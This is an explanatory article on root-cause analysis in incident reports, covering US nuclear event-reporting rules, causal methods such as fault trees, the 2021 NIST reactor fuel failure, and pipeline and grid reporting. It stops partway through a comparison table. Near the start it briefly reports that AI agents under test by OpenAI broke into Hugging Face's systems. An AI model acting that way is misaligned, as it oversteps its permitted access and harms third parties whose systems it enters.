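# Root-cause accounts in incident reports, from regulated utilities to frontier AI

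## Incidents, reports and who writes them

A root-cause account is the part of an incident report in which an organisation traces a failure of its technology to a cause whose removal should prevent a repeat. Operators of nuclear plants, power grids and pipelines have long written such accounts, usually because a regulator required them. In 2026 companies that build the most advanced AI systems were writing them too, mostly without needing a regulator's agreement.

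Nuclear power is the standard example of a high-hazard technology, one in which a single failure can severely harm many people, including people who have no part in running it. On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Regulated utilities, companies that supply services such as electricity or gas under safety rules or prices set by public bodies, mostly report far less serious events. For example, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #3* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes how workers at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee shut down the Unit 2 reactor by hand and told the federal regulator about it. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2026, AI agents (models that act on computers instead of only answering questions) broke into the systems of Hugging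 Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI published its own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August.

In all of these settings, an incident is an unplanned event that caused or could have caused harm, and that the operator must record or report under a rule or its own policy. The operator is the utility, reactor licence holder or AI developer that runs the technology and is accountable for the incident.

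A US nuclear plant's incident report may have to discuss a failure that never happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects US reactors, gave an example in its *Licensee Event Report System* (1983), the rule that, much amended, still governs written reports. A safety pump fails because someone lubricated it badly, and the backup pump, lubricated the same way, would probably have failed too. The plant must report the first pump's failure and discuss the backup's potential failure, even if nobody needed either pump that day.

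### From the first call to the published lesson

NRC training material gives two reasons for requiring utilities to report incidents: to help with emergency response, and to feed operating experience back into the running of plants. Different documents serve these two purposes, and they are written at different times.

The notification is a short notice that an incident has occurred, and the cause need not be known yet. A reactor operator makes it to the NRC's operations centre, normally by telephone, within one, four or eight hours. Travers (2000), in *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors*, tied each deadline to how soon the agency might have to act. Operators must report a declared emergency within one hour. They have four hours to report an unplanned rapid shutdown of a running reactor, because the NRC may want to start following the plant's condition.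 The same deadline applies to a planned press release about public health or safety, because the NRC may have to answer worried members of the public. Operators have eight hours when the most urgent step would be something like launching a special inspection within about a day. The agency posts the notices online, and its *Event Notification Reports* go back to 1999.

The NRC has proposed dropping the notice requirement for certain non-emergency events. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports a much broader plan to rewrite the agency's rules on reactor licensing and oversight.

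The written report follows weeks later. For reactors, this is the Licensee Event Report, which the company holding the licence must submit within 60 days of discovering the event, according to the eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the government's online text of the rule, as it stood in July 2026. The NRC originally considered a fifteen-day deadline but settled on thirty days in 1983, after many utilities asked for at least that long and one commenter estimated that anything faster would require about 40 extra person-years of work annually across the industry. NRC rules also require facilities that handle nuclear fuel to report promptly to the operations centre and follow up in writing within 60 days.

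NRC engineers use the utility's report to look for trends and for small events that might foreshadow a serious accident. The narrative must also make sense to readers who know how commercial reactors work but are unfamiliar with this particular one. In 1983, utilities objected that the NRC already had much of the background on file. The agency trimmed the requirement but held that readers should be able to follow an event without finding other documents, which the public in particular might struggle to obtain.

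The operator also makes the first judgement about whether an event is reportable. In the pump example, that judgement depends on what an engineer thinks would have happened to the backup, and competent engineers can disagree. The NRC publishes guidance on such questions. Lewin (2013) revised it in *Event Reporting Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* because ambiguities in the previous edition had made several reporting disputes hard to settle.

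The utility investigates first because it has the equipment, the logs and the people who were on shift. By 1983 the NRC already expected utilities to evaluate significant events internally. The agency sends its own investigators to the most serious events. Callan (1998), in *Proposed Streamlining and Consolidation of AEOD Functions and Responsibilities*, traces the programme behind these investigations to 1985, when Congress had told the NRC to study whether the country needed a separate nuclear safety organisation. Brookhaven National Laboratory carried out the study and judged the NRC's existing investigations competent, but suggested improvements. The agency built those improvements into a programme whose investigators work independently of the staff who had licensed and inspected the plant. Otherwise, an inspector who had passed the plant would be partly investigating his own work.

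Corrective actions are the changes an operator makes to remove a cause or keep it from acting again, such as redesigning a valve or rewriting a procedure. The utility describes the actions it plans in the written report, and many of them have not been carried out when it submits the report.

Published lessons come last, and different people usually write them. NRC staff study events across many plants and send the industry information notices, bulletins and generic letters about problems that could recur elsewhere. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body founded in 1979, does its own analysis and passes the results to utilities. The intended readers are mostly at plants where nothing has gone wrong yet. *Task I.E*, the NRC's record of its reforms after Three Mile Island, describes them as the people who run plants and the people who train them.

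### Receiving a report and accepting its claims

The utility has to submit its report by the sixtieth day, even if it hasn't found the cause. The rule requires the cause of each failure only "if known", because the criteria the NRC chose in 1983 for what must be reported depend mainly on the nature and consequences of an event and generally don't mention causes. The NRC did not, for instance, require a report of every human error. A utility can therefore be certain that it must report a failure without knowing what caused it.

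The fact that a regulator has a report on file therefore shows little about whether it accepts the report's claims. A regulator accepts a claim when it decides to rely on it, for example by allowing a restart or closing a case. The first version of a report may not contain enough to support that decision. If the NRC thinks an unusually complex or significant event needs fuller treatment, it can demand additional information in writing.

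This power is narrower than the one in the NRC's draft rule, which would have let staff ask a utility to carry out an engineering evaluation of an especially significant event and describe the results. Several commenters objected to the burden, and the final rule requires the utility only to hand over the information. The rule therefore does not guarantee that the utility will do the analysis needed to determine the cause, and someone at the agency may have to do it.

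An incident report contains several claims, and a regulator can rely on one while doubting another. The most important claims are about what happened, why it happened, whether the operator has fixed the problem, and whether the operator deserves relief.

Instruments can normally settle a claim about what happened, such as the minute a pump stopped, but even this can be uncertain in the first hours. On the afternoon of the Three Mile Island accident, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, told a press conference that the company running the plant had given "conflicting information", according to *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, from the advocacy group TMIA.

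It is harder to establish why the pump stopped. An engineer who takes it apart can see that the lubrication was bad, but needs an argument, and perhaps a test, to show that bad lubrication, and not a worn bearing that was about to fail anyway, stopped the pump. Examining the bearing will also not show how the maintenance staff missed the mistake.

When the utility says it has fixed the problem, it is predicting that the problem won't recur. Changing the oil in both pumps is little evidence of that if the maintenance procedure that led to the mistake is still in use. A careful regulator might want to see the new procedure, and then some months of the pumps working, before relying on the claim.

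A relief claim is a request to be spared a cost or penalty because of what caused the incident. For example, a utility may have bought electricity while its reactor was down and want its customers to cover the cost. Whether they should may depend on whether the utility was careless, so the utility has a financial interest in how it explains the cause. It may also have to persuade a second regulator. The NRC oversees safety at US reactors, while state commissions commonly decide what a utility may charge. A commissioner deciding who should pay may look for different evidence than an engineer checking that a pump will run.

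### How nuclear event reporting began

Before 1979 the NRC received plenty of reports but did too little with them. Callan describes an agency occupied with reviewing designs and licensing new plants. Utilities sent it an enormous amount of operating data, but the reporting requirements varied from plant to plant and did not separate the significant from the trivial, and the NRC had no systematic way to evaluate the data. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had created an office to study event reports in 1972, but the NRC dismantled it in a reorganisation three years later.

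In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no dedicated programme for analysing operating experience and passing on the lessons. The commissioners responded in February 1979 by asking their staff for a briefing, but the accident at Three Mile Island happened before the briefing took place.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, investigators discovered that virtually identical events had occurred twice before. One took place in 1974 at Beznau in Switzerland, but the NRC heard of it only after the accident. The other took place in September 1977 at Davis-Besse in Ohio, at a similar reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Davis-Besse is the more instructive case because the utility, the manufacturer and the NRC had all analysed it. But the NRC's analysis was not comprehensive, and there was no effective system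 for telling other plants, so the lessons never reached the utility that ran Three Mile Island. A warning might not have changed what the plant's operators did.

In July 1979 the NRC's commissioners approved a new office to analyze operating data. It would report directly to the agency's most senior manager, to keep it independent of the licensing and inspection staff. An interim version opened in October. When the office gave its first briefing, NRC chairman John Ahearne said that examining Three Mile Island had helped convince the commissioners that the office was "absolutely essential".

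A uniform reporting rule took four more years. The NRC wanted to make utilities' voluntary contributions to a database of equipment failures mandatory, and most commenters opposed this. In 1981 INPO offered to manage and fund the database. The NRC dropped its plan for mandatory contributions but explicitly warned that it might return to rulemaking if utilities did not take part. It kept the requirement for detailed narratives of significant events, which became the 1983 rule. That rule took effect on 1 January 1984 and gave every operating nuclear plant in the country a single set of reporting requirements.

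Callan argued in 1998 that better reporting rules, better inspection and the growth of INPO had weakened the case for keeping the data office at its existing size, and proposed moving its functions elsewhere in the agency. The office no longer existed by November 1999, when the NRC sent licensees its *Sources of Information Previously Published in the AEOD Annual Report* (1999), but the written reports continued.

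### AI reports without a regulator to accept them

Some of what Callan describes from the 1970s also applies to AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares existing frameworks and finds that they differ on what an AI incident is, how to classify one and what to report. It singles out the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap. It also finds no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, so the equivalent of the second pump, a failure that had yet to happen, may never be recorded.

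The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to notify public authorities of certain incidents within days. The categories are narrow, though, and most depend on harm that has already occurred. Many incidents that a developer might want to explain, or outsiders might want explained, will fall outside them. A duty to report by a deadline also ensures only that the authorities receive a report.

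A developer that publishes an account of an incident usually decides for itself how much to disclose, when the explanation is good enough and when to restart the system. Its readers are customers, researchers, journalists and competitors. They may doubt the account, and a few may be able to check parts of it, but they cannot usually delay the restart until they get a better one. These reports make claims about what the AI system did, why it did it and what the company has since changed. When a reactor restarts after a serious failure, an outsider can ask which regulator relied on which of those claims, but an AI developer may not have had to convince anyone outside the company before restarting its system.

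## What a root cause is

NRC rules ask a reactor operator for the cause of each failure, if known, but most failures have several causes. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which has its own rules for investigating accidents at its sites, sorts causes into three types. In a 2006 glossary, DOE defines the direct cause as the event or condition that immediately caused the failure. Contributing causes together make a failure more likely, but none would cause it alone. Root causes are those that, if corrected, would prevent the failure from recurring. An earlier standard, DOE (1993), also states that root causes explain why the direct causes existed.

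Suppose the badly lubricated pump in the NRC's example stopped because its bearing seized. The seized bearing is the direct cause. The technician used the wrong oil because the maintenance procedure specified it, so the error in the procedure is a candidate root cause. The technician was also working alone, which is a contributing cause because it reduced the chance that anyone would spot the mistake.

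The line between contributing and root causes is less clear than these definitions suggest. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022), which governs extra inspections of power reactors whose safety performance has declined, calls a cause contributing if it would not create the occurrence by itself. But the error in the procedure would not have stopped the pump by itself either, because someone had to follow the procedure and the pump had to run long enough to ruin the bearing. Almost nothing causes a failure alone, so a root cause differs from a contributing cause in the prediction that correcting it will prevent a repeat.

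The same document gives four criteria that a valid root cause generally meets:

1. The problem would not have occurred without it.
2. The problem will not recur if the operator corrects it.
3. Correcting it will also prevent similar problems.
4. It is specific enough that the operator can realistically correct it.

The wrong oil meets the first criterion but not the second, because the faulty procedure would still be in use. "Human error" fails the fourth because it is too general to correct. The error in the procedure comes closer to meeting the criteria, although a technician could still pick up the wrong drum even with a perfect procedure. The second criterion would rule out nearly every cause if read literally, but the NRC's wording includes "generally", which allows for exceptions.

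### The counterfactual test and the stop rule

The first criterion is a counterfactual test. The investigator asks whether the failure would still have happened without the supposed cause.

Too many factors pass the counterfactual test. The pump would not have stopped that day if the technician had been ill, if the plant had bought a different pump, or if nobody had built the plant. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) attributed several disasters to many causal factors, each "necessary but singly insufficient". Every necessary factor passes the test, so it gives an investigator no reason to pick one over another.

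The test can also miss a real cause. If the wrong oil made the bearing seize, but the bearing was so worn that it would have seized that afternoon anyway, the pump would have stopped even with the right oil. An investigator can partly avoid this problem by describing the failure more precisely, for example by asking why the bearing seized at that minute and with those scratches on it.

Causes go back indefinitely, so an investigator needs a stop rule, a criterion for when to stop tracing them. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that identifying an accident's causes afterwards relies on a pragmatic stop rule, so where the investigator stops depends partly on their purposes and circumstances. One investigator may stop when the records run out, and another on reaching something the organisation knows how to fix. Two investigators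 who agree on every fact can therefore name different root causes.

Investigators may also stop at a cause that seems too familiar to need explaining. Rasmussen observed that the root cause they name is typically an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver. Organisations then put great effort into training and safety campaigns.

The NRC has its own stop rule. Its procedure for inspectors at power reactors, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), tells them to check that the utility kept asking "why?" until the causes were beyond its control. If lightning damages a plant, the lightning can be a cause but not a root cause, because the utility can't prevent lightning strikes. The utility's failure to plan for lightning can be a root cause.

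This rule directs the investigation past the technician and towards management, but people can disagree about what a utility can control. A utility might say that it could not control a shortage of experienced technicians, and an inspector might reply that it could have trained some. The rule also excludes causes outside the utility. If NRC inspectors had overlooked the faulty procedure for years, their mistake could not be a root cause under this rule, however much it mattered.

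The 2026 procedure also lists common mistakes in root-cause analysis, and the pump can illustrate several. "Lubrication failure" only renames the effect. "Poor maintenance" is a category of causes rather than a specific one. "The technician broke the rules" presents the violation of a requirement as a cause without explaining why the technician broke them.

### Four methods of finding causes

The NRC lets the utility choose its method but expects the method to be systematic. The NRC's 2026 procedure briefly describes eight common methods. Four of them are enough to show how differently investigators can approach the same pump.

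The simplest way to find a root cause is to ask "why" repeatedly. The investigator writes down the failure, asks why it happened, checks the answer against the evidence, and then asks why the cause given in that answer occurred. For example, a pump stopped because its bearing seized, and the bearing seized because the oil was too thin. The procedure specified that oil because an engineer had copied the line from the procedure for another pump. Nobody noticed the mistake because the plant did not require a second engineer to check such changes. The investigator can stop there because the plant can introduce a check. The investigator can then read the chain backwards to see whether each cause leads to the next.

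This method's weakness is that every answer leaves other questions unasked. An investigator who had asked why nobody noticed the bearing getting hot would have ended up studying the alarms. The NRC lists leaving out other causal chains as a common mistake.

To make an event and causal-factor chart, the investigator first lays out the events on a timeline, each with one actor and one action: the engineer edits the procedure, the technician oils the first pump, the technician oils the backup, an operator starts the first pump, the bearing seizes. Under each event, the investigator lists the conditions that affected it, such as the technician working alone. The investigator marks which items have evidence behind them and which are guesses, then applies the counterfactual test to each one. Those that pass are the causal factors, and the investigator asks why each of them was there. The chart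 takes longer than a single chain of questions, but it shows several chains at once. It also shows gaps in the record, such as three weeks in which nobody recorded the bearing's temperature.

In barrier analysis, the investigator lists the protections that should have stood between the hazard and the harm, then asks whether each one existed and worked, and if not, why not. For the pump, the list might include a label on the oil drum, a second engineer's check of the procedure, a test run after maintenance, and a rule against servicing both pumps on the same day. A chain of "why" questions about the first pump might never reach the rule about servicing, because it would have protected only the backup. Barrier analysis is better at finding missing protections than at explaining why the plant never had them.

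A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event, which the analyst writes at the top. The analyst writes the events that could cause it underneath, joined by gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The analyst repeats this for each new event until reaching ones whose probabilities are known or can be estimated.

Suppose the top event is that both pumps fail when the plant needs them. Either each pump fails for its own reasons, or a single lubrication mistake disables both. Say each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing for its own reasons, and the chance of a shared lubrication mistake is 1 in 1,000. An AND gate joins the two separate failures, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. An OR gate at the top joins the two routes, so the analyst adds their probabilities, ignoring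 the tiny overlap: 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011. The lubrication mistake accounts for about 91% of the risk.

| Plant | Separate failures | Shared lubrication mistake | Chance that all pumps fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 0.0001 | 0.001 | about 0.0011 |
| Three pumps, lubricated the same way | 0.000001 | 0.001 | about 0.0010 |
| Two pumps, with lubrication mistakes ten times rarer | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | about 0.0002 |

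A third pump would cut the risk by about 9%, and a better lubrication procedure would cut it by about 82%. After a failure, an investigator can use the same tree without the numbers and cross off branches as the evidence rules them out. The result depends on whether the analyst thought of the right branches. An analyst who left out the shared lubrication mistake would have put the risk at 1 in 10,000, eleven times too low.

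### The fuel failure at the NIST reactor

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs a 20-megawatt research reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland. On 3 February 2021, one of the reactor's fuel elements partly melted. According to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022), six workers had radioactive contamination on them, but the highest dose a member of the public could have received was well under 0.5 millirem, against an annual limit of 100.

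Each fuel element sits in a metal grid, and a latch keeps it in place. At the time, operators could not see whether a latch had closed and had to check it with a long tool. On 4 January, during refuelling, the day shift put element S-1175 into position and latched it properly. The operators then used the tool to measure the element's height, and NRC inspectors who watched the video concluded that they had probably knocked the latch loose while doing so. The height gauge was too imprecise to show whether the element was latched.

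That evening another shift was supposed to check each latch by turning the tool anticlockwise, which would also have closed a loose one. The two operators turned it clockwise and bypassed a clutch designed to prevent this. One had never done the check or been trained in it, and the other had done it once, more than two years earlier. Neither followed the written procedure, and their crew chief was in the control room.

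Over the next month operators started and stopped the coolant pumps more than 40 times. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023) says this moved the unlatched element out of line. It rose three or four inches and tilted, so too little coolant flowed through it. During the startup on 3 February, when the reactor reached about 17 megawatts, its power suddenly dropped and radiation readings began to climb. Ninety seconds after the drop, a radiation alarm triggered an automatic shutdown.

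Even the direct cause depends on how finely the investigator divides the chain of events. The inspector general names the unlatched element as the direct cause, but an engineer could just as well name the lack of coolant, which came between the loose latch and the melting.

NIST investigated in two stages. A working group, made up mostly of reactor operations and engineering staff and chaired by their chief, reported five root causes in May 2021:

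- Training had not made operators proficient at refuelling.
- Supervision was inconsistent, and supervisors had too little training for refuelling.
- The procedure for checking latches left out necessary steps.
- Operators did not follow procedures, and supervisors did not make them.
- The equipment could not confirm that an element was latched.

In August a second group agreed with all five causes and added two less direct ones. One was the effects of change: staff had left, some shifts rarely refuelled, and the refuelling tools had worn out or been replaced. The other was a culture of complacency among operations staff.

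The equipment problem resulted from a purchasing decision. Between 2016 and 2020 NIST replaced its 30 refuelling tools with new ones of slightly different dimensions, and operators could no longer tell from a height check whether an element was fully or only partly latched. The NRC's inspectors thought NIST should have applied to change its licence, which still allowed operators to rely on height checks.

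The inspectors found NIST's root causes reasonable but called the analysis incomplete. NIST had not considered whether the repeated pump starts had helped to dislodge the element, or whether the latch had failed mechanically. The inspectors saw no sign of mechanical failure on the video they watched, but thought the analysis should have discussed even possible causes that were easy to refute.

One gap in the analysis concealed a factual error. Unlatched elements had previously made the NIST reactor's power swing by 5 to 7%. In its first report, NIST put the swings before this accident at 1 to 2% and said operators probably could not have seen them. After the inspectors questioned this, NIST re-examined its data and found swings of nearly 5%.

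NIST's reports had also left out most of the history. They discussed unlatched elements from 1981 and 1993, but staff told the inspectors about others from 1984, 1986, 2003, 2004, 2008 and 2009, few of which had any records. In 2012 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency had recommended that NIST develop a corrective action programme, a system for tracking problems until someone fixes them. An audit in March 2019 still recommended a formal programme, and another that October warned of complacency.

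The inspectors therefore traced the failure further up the organisation. They found that NIST had no effective system for finding and resolving problems, and that its managers had failed to provide the equipment, procedures and training needed for safe operation. NIST said the inspectors' report confirmed and expanded on many aspects of its own analysis, which it had asked four outside experts to review.

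In 2023 the inspector general traced the accident's causes one step further back, to the NRC itself. NRC inspectors had not watched a latch check at NIST in the five years before the accident. They had read the audit reports but not followed up on the warnings about training and safety culture, and they had missed records that showed unlatched elements. The earlier special inspection could hardly have reached this conclusion, because its charter covered NIST's conduct and not the NRC's.

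### Whether complex failures have a root

Some safety researchers think investigators should stop talking about root causes. In *The Field Guide*, a handbook on understanding human error, Dekker (2017) says there is no such thing as a root or primary cause, because accidents result from multiple factors. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* criticises modelling accidents as chains of events. Choosing which events and conditions belong in the chain is subjective, and modelling accidents this way tends to give too little weight to systemic factors, such as pressure to keep to a production schedule.

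Critics also argue that investigators find what they look for. Every method is based on a theory of how accidents happen, usually that one thing causes the next, and investigators may not notice the theory. Deadlines and the search for someone to hold liable narrow the investigation further.

The NIST case gives this argument some support. NIST's second group sorted the root causes into management systems, training, procedures and equipment, categories based on two established investigation methods. The safety-culture specialists sent by the NRC found weaknesses in safety culture, and the inspector general, whose job is to examine the NRC, found weaknesses in the NRC.

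Each of them may still have been right. The best evidence for the organisational causes is that outside reviewers had described many of them before the accident, so the reviewers could not have been inferring them from a melted fuel element. This evidence is also limited, because auditors recommend better training and procedures at many places that never have an accident.

People also tend to shorten a list of causes when they pass it on. The headline of an American Nuclear Society news item, *Root causes of NIST reactor alert point to operator training*, gives only one part of NIST's analysis. DOE (2005), in a draft glossary, tried to discourage such shortening by advising investigators to avoid the word "cause" in the singular.

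The main defence of root causes is that a regulator has to decide what an operator must change. A cause that the operator can correct gives the regulator something to check. The regulator can require a camera that shows whether a latch has closed, and send someone to see whether staff use it, but it can't order a plant to be less complex in general. This doesn't require a single root cause. The NRC's procedure says that complex problems may have more than one, and when NIST named seven, NRC inspectors complained that the analysis had left some out.

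That answers the objection to a single root cause, but not the objection that choosing root causes is partly subjective. Under the NRC's fourth criterion, the choice depends on the operator's budget and skills as well as on what happened, because a root cause must be something the operator can realistically correct. A rule that favours correctable causes can also favour cheap corrections. NIST acknowledged that redesigning the latch was an obvious option, but warned that a new design might have unforeseen effects and proposed mostly administrative changes. The inspectors noted that a redesign could prevent a repeat.

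Power-reactor operators also have a reason to name a root cause, even if they accept Dekker's argument and don't believe there is one. If a utility's analysis of a significant problem contains no root cause that fits the NRC's definition, the agency's inspectors must treat this as a weakness and look further.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what it means to call something a root cause. A root cause is hard to defend as a discovery about where an accident began, but easier to defend as an evidence-backed proposal about what to change first.

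### How well root-cause analysis works

If a root cause is a prediction that a correction will prevent a repeat, the obvious test is whether the failure comes back. Most studies of root-cause analysis come from hospitals, which have many more incidents to compare than reactors do. Their results are weak evidence about utilities because hospital investigators work under different pressures. A hospital can usually keep treating patients after an incident without first persuading a regulator that it has found the cause.

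Serious failures at a single reactor are too rare for recurrence to be much of a test. NIST had unlatched elements in at least nine of the 41 years from 1981 to 2021. If the chance was the same every year and the corrective actions did nothing, there would still be about a 29% chance of five years without another case, and about an 8% chance of ten. NIST went eleven calendar years without a known case between the 2009 and 2021 events, so a procedure change made after 2009 could have appeared successful for a decade.

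These figures are rough because the records are poor, and they probably miss some cases. They still show why a regulator can't just wait to see whether a root-cause analysis was right. The NRC's inspectors instead looked at whether the corrections were likely to last. They doubted that NIST had enough resources to keep training staff and updating procedures while running the reactor on its previous schedule.

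Near misses can provide evidence sooner than another accident would. After the accident, in which a fuel element melted, NIST checked the other latches and found three more elements that were not fully latched, although they had stayed in position. NIST's operators now have to check every latch with a camera inside the reactor vessel. If they record each partly closed latch, NIST will learn after a few refuellings whether its new training and procedures are working.

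## What the written account must contain

A causal narrative is a written account that puts events in order and explains how each led to the next, with evidence for each link. The Licensee Event Report, which US reactor operators send the NRC within 60 days of discovering an incident, must come close to being a causal narrative. *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* (eCFR) requires a short abstract, a narrative, an assessment of the safety consequences, the planned corrective actions, any similar earlier events at the same plant, and the name of someone who can answer questions.

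The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, usually called NUREG-1022 and revised by Lewin in 2013, explains how to write each part. It describes what NRC staff will accept, but only the rule is legally binding.

### The parts of the report

The narrative has no set format. It has to make sense to an engineer from another plant, so the utility should explain any unusual features of its own plant that affected the event. It should also describe the event as the people in the control room experienced it, including what they misunderstood. For example, gas trapped in the pipe leading to a water-level gauge can make the reading wrong. If the narrative gives only the true level, readers will think the operators ignored it, so it should also give the gauge reading, which explains why they did nothing.

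The utility then describes the plant's condition before the event, such as its power level, and lists any equipment that was already out of order and contributed to the event. If there was none, the utility should say so, according to the guidance. Otherwise a reader couldn't tell whether there was none or the utility had left it out.

Each major occurrence needs a date and an approximate time. Under the guidance, the utility should also state when any failed equipment was last shown to work, and how it knows. In the example of the badly lubricated pump, suppose the technician used the wrong oil on 1 March, the pump passed a test on 10 March, and it failed on 31 March. These dates show that the plant may have lacked a working pump for up to three weeks. They also show that the pump could run for a while on the wrong oil, so the utility's explanation must be consistent with that.

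Sometimes nobody knows when a problem began. In the NRC's example, a utility discovers a design flaw on 27 March 1997 in a component installed in the spring of 1986. The utility enters the discovery date on the form, but in the narrative it should estimate when the flaw arose and state how long the component was in service. A utility must report an event if it occurred within three years of its discovery.

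For each failed component, the utility gives the failure mode, the mechanism and the effect, if it knows them. The mode is how the component failed, such as a pump stopping. The mechanism is the immediate cause, such as a bearing seizing. The effect is what the plant lost, such as half its emergency cooling. The utility also gives the manufacturer and model, so other plants can check whether they use the same model.

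The NRC's 1983 rule required utilities to classify every personnel error by type, such as misreading the situation or making a mistake in following a procedure. The current rule instead requires them to describe the causes and circumstances of each root cause that involves human performance. The guidance lists seven areas to consider: procedures, training, communication, the design of displays and controls, supervision, fitness for duty, and everyday work practices. It also calls for utilities to say whether the people involved were contractors and whether they were short of time.

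This guidance is more lenient about root causes than the NRC's inspectors are. In one of its examples, a valve stem breaks because someone adjusted a switch badly during maintenance, and the utility may name "personnel error" as the root cause. Inspectors applying the NRC's criteria for extra inspections would probably reject that as too general to correct. Under the reporting guidance, the utility should also explain any faulty procedure or poor training behind the error. The guidance rejects "Personnel Error Causes Reactor Trip" as a title because a person can cause a reactor trip, or rapid shutdown, in countless ways. It recommends "Technician Inadvertently Injected Signal Resulting in a Reactor Trip", which states what the technician did but not why.

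The safety assessment covers what could have happened as well as what did. If something fails at 15% power and the same failure at full power would have been much worse, the utility must assess the worse case too. The alternative conditions must be reasonable and credible, and the NRC doesn't expect extraordinary studies. But a utility that says an event had no significance for public safety has to explain why.

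Under corrective actions, the utility describes repairs and longer-term changes, and says whether it has made them. It should also describe work on similar equipment, so that if the plant drained the wrong oil from the first pump, a reader can check whether it also drained the backup.

Finally, the utility refers to similar earlier events and, if any were significant, explains why the previous corrective action did not prevent this one. This may be the most revealing part of the report, because readers can check an earlier root cause against what happened next, but it has large gaps. The utility decides how far back to look, and the guidance suggests that two years may be more than enough for frequent events. The rule also covers only events that the utility knows about at the same plant. It would not have required a report on Three Mile Island to mention the earlier valve failure at Davis-Besse,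 which another utility ran.

### What "if known" allows

The words "if known" appear twice in the rule's list of contents, once for the cause of each failure or personnel error and once for the mode, mechanism and effect of each component failure. The plant's condition beforehand, the times and the safety assessment are listed without that qualifier.

A utility that files a report without knowing the cause must still describe any corrective actions it plans, but these can only be provisional. If it doesn't know why a bearing seized, it can replace the bearing, inspect the backup pump and send the broken parts to a laboratory, but it can't claim to have removed the cause.

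Under the guidance, a utility in this position should say what further investigation it plans. It ticks a box on the form to show that a supplemental report will follow and enters the expected submission date. That date is a target and "not a regulatory commitment".

Finding the cause does not automatically trigger a supplement either. The guidance calls for one if the new information would significantly change a reader's view of the event's course or consequences, or if the utility substantially changes its corrective actions. Suppose the utility has already replaced the bearing and changed the oil in both pumps, and the laboratory then confirms that the oil was to blame. This finding does not change the course or consequences of the event, and the utility plans no further action. Read literally, the guidance would let the utility leave the original report unchanged, with the cause still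 missing.

A conscientious utility would probably send the supplement anyway, and the NRC can demand more information about the most serious or complex events. Under the 1983 rule's explanatory text, the NRC and the utility agree on a deadline for the reply. But the rule sets no deadline for finding the cause of an ordinary failure.

When a utility revises a report, it has to submit the full report again, with a line in the margin beside each change. The new version replaces the old one in the NRC's database. Later readers get a single up-to-date account, but have to go back to the earlier version to see what the utility used to think.

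The start of the 60 days is also somewhat flexible, because it depends on when a problem counts as discovered. Sometimes a plant finds something odd and needs further analysis to tell whether it has seriously weakened a safety barrier or significantly reduced safety. In 2024, the NRC's second supplement to NUREG-1022 defined discovery in such cases as the moment the analysis confirms the problem. The NRC wanted to avoid a stream of notifications that utilities would later retract. But a slow analysis postpones the report, although under the guidance the effort should match the possible safety significance.

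These allowances are defensible because, if the form required a cause by day 60, utilities that had not found one would guess, and readers could not tell those guesses from causes that engineers had established. Leaving the cause blank is more useful than guessing, provided that someone follows it up.

### Newer reactors, pipelines and the power grid

The NRC left these requirements mostly unchanged in Part 53, a new set of rules for commercial reactors that it affirmed on 25 March 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes Part 53 as a voluntary alternative to the existing licensing routes. The new event-report section, eCFR's *§ 53.1640 Licensee event report system*, keeps the 60-day deadline, the narrative for knowledgeable outsiders and both uses of "if known".

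Part 53 changes which events must be reported. The older rule names systems, such as emergency core cooling, that may not exist in a new type of reactor, so Part 53 refers instead to whatever equipment each design relies on for its safety functions. It also drops the requirement to label each component with a standard industry code. Many utilities called those codes a burden in 1983, but the NRC insisted on them because they made it possible to compare reports from different plants.

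US pipeline operators report to the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), whose rules have traditionally given them 30 days to file a written report. On the forms PHMSA introduced in 2010, the operator chose one apparent cause from headings such as corrosion, excavation damage, equipment failure and incorrect operation. The operator then answered questions specific to that heading and wrote a narrative.

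An operator that didn't know the cause could select "unknown", but then had to indicate whether the investigation had ended without finding the cause or was still under way. If it was still under way, the operator had to file a supplemental report. This is clearer than a blank space because anyone searching the database can count the two kinds of investigation separately.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Its event-reporting standard, EOP-004-4, requires grid companies to report certain events within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day. Companies can rarely establish the cause of a large blackout by then, and the first report mainly identifies the type of event.

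Companies provide the explanation through a separate, voluntary process. They write a brief report and, for larger events, a fuller event analysis report. NERC and its regional bodies then assign the cause codes, whereas a reactor operator chooses the code for its own failure. NERC's codes have branches for design, equipment, individual human performance, management, communication and training, and there is another code for reports with too little information to determine the cause.

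| Regime | First written report | What it must contain about causes | Duty to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors under the existing rule (10 CFR 50.73) | 60 days after discovery | Cause of each failure or personnel error, and each component's failure mode and mechanism, if known | If the NRC asks in writing; guidance also asks for a revision after substantial changes |
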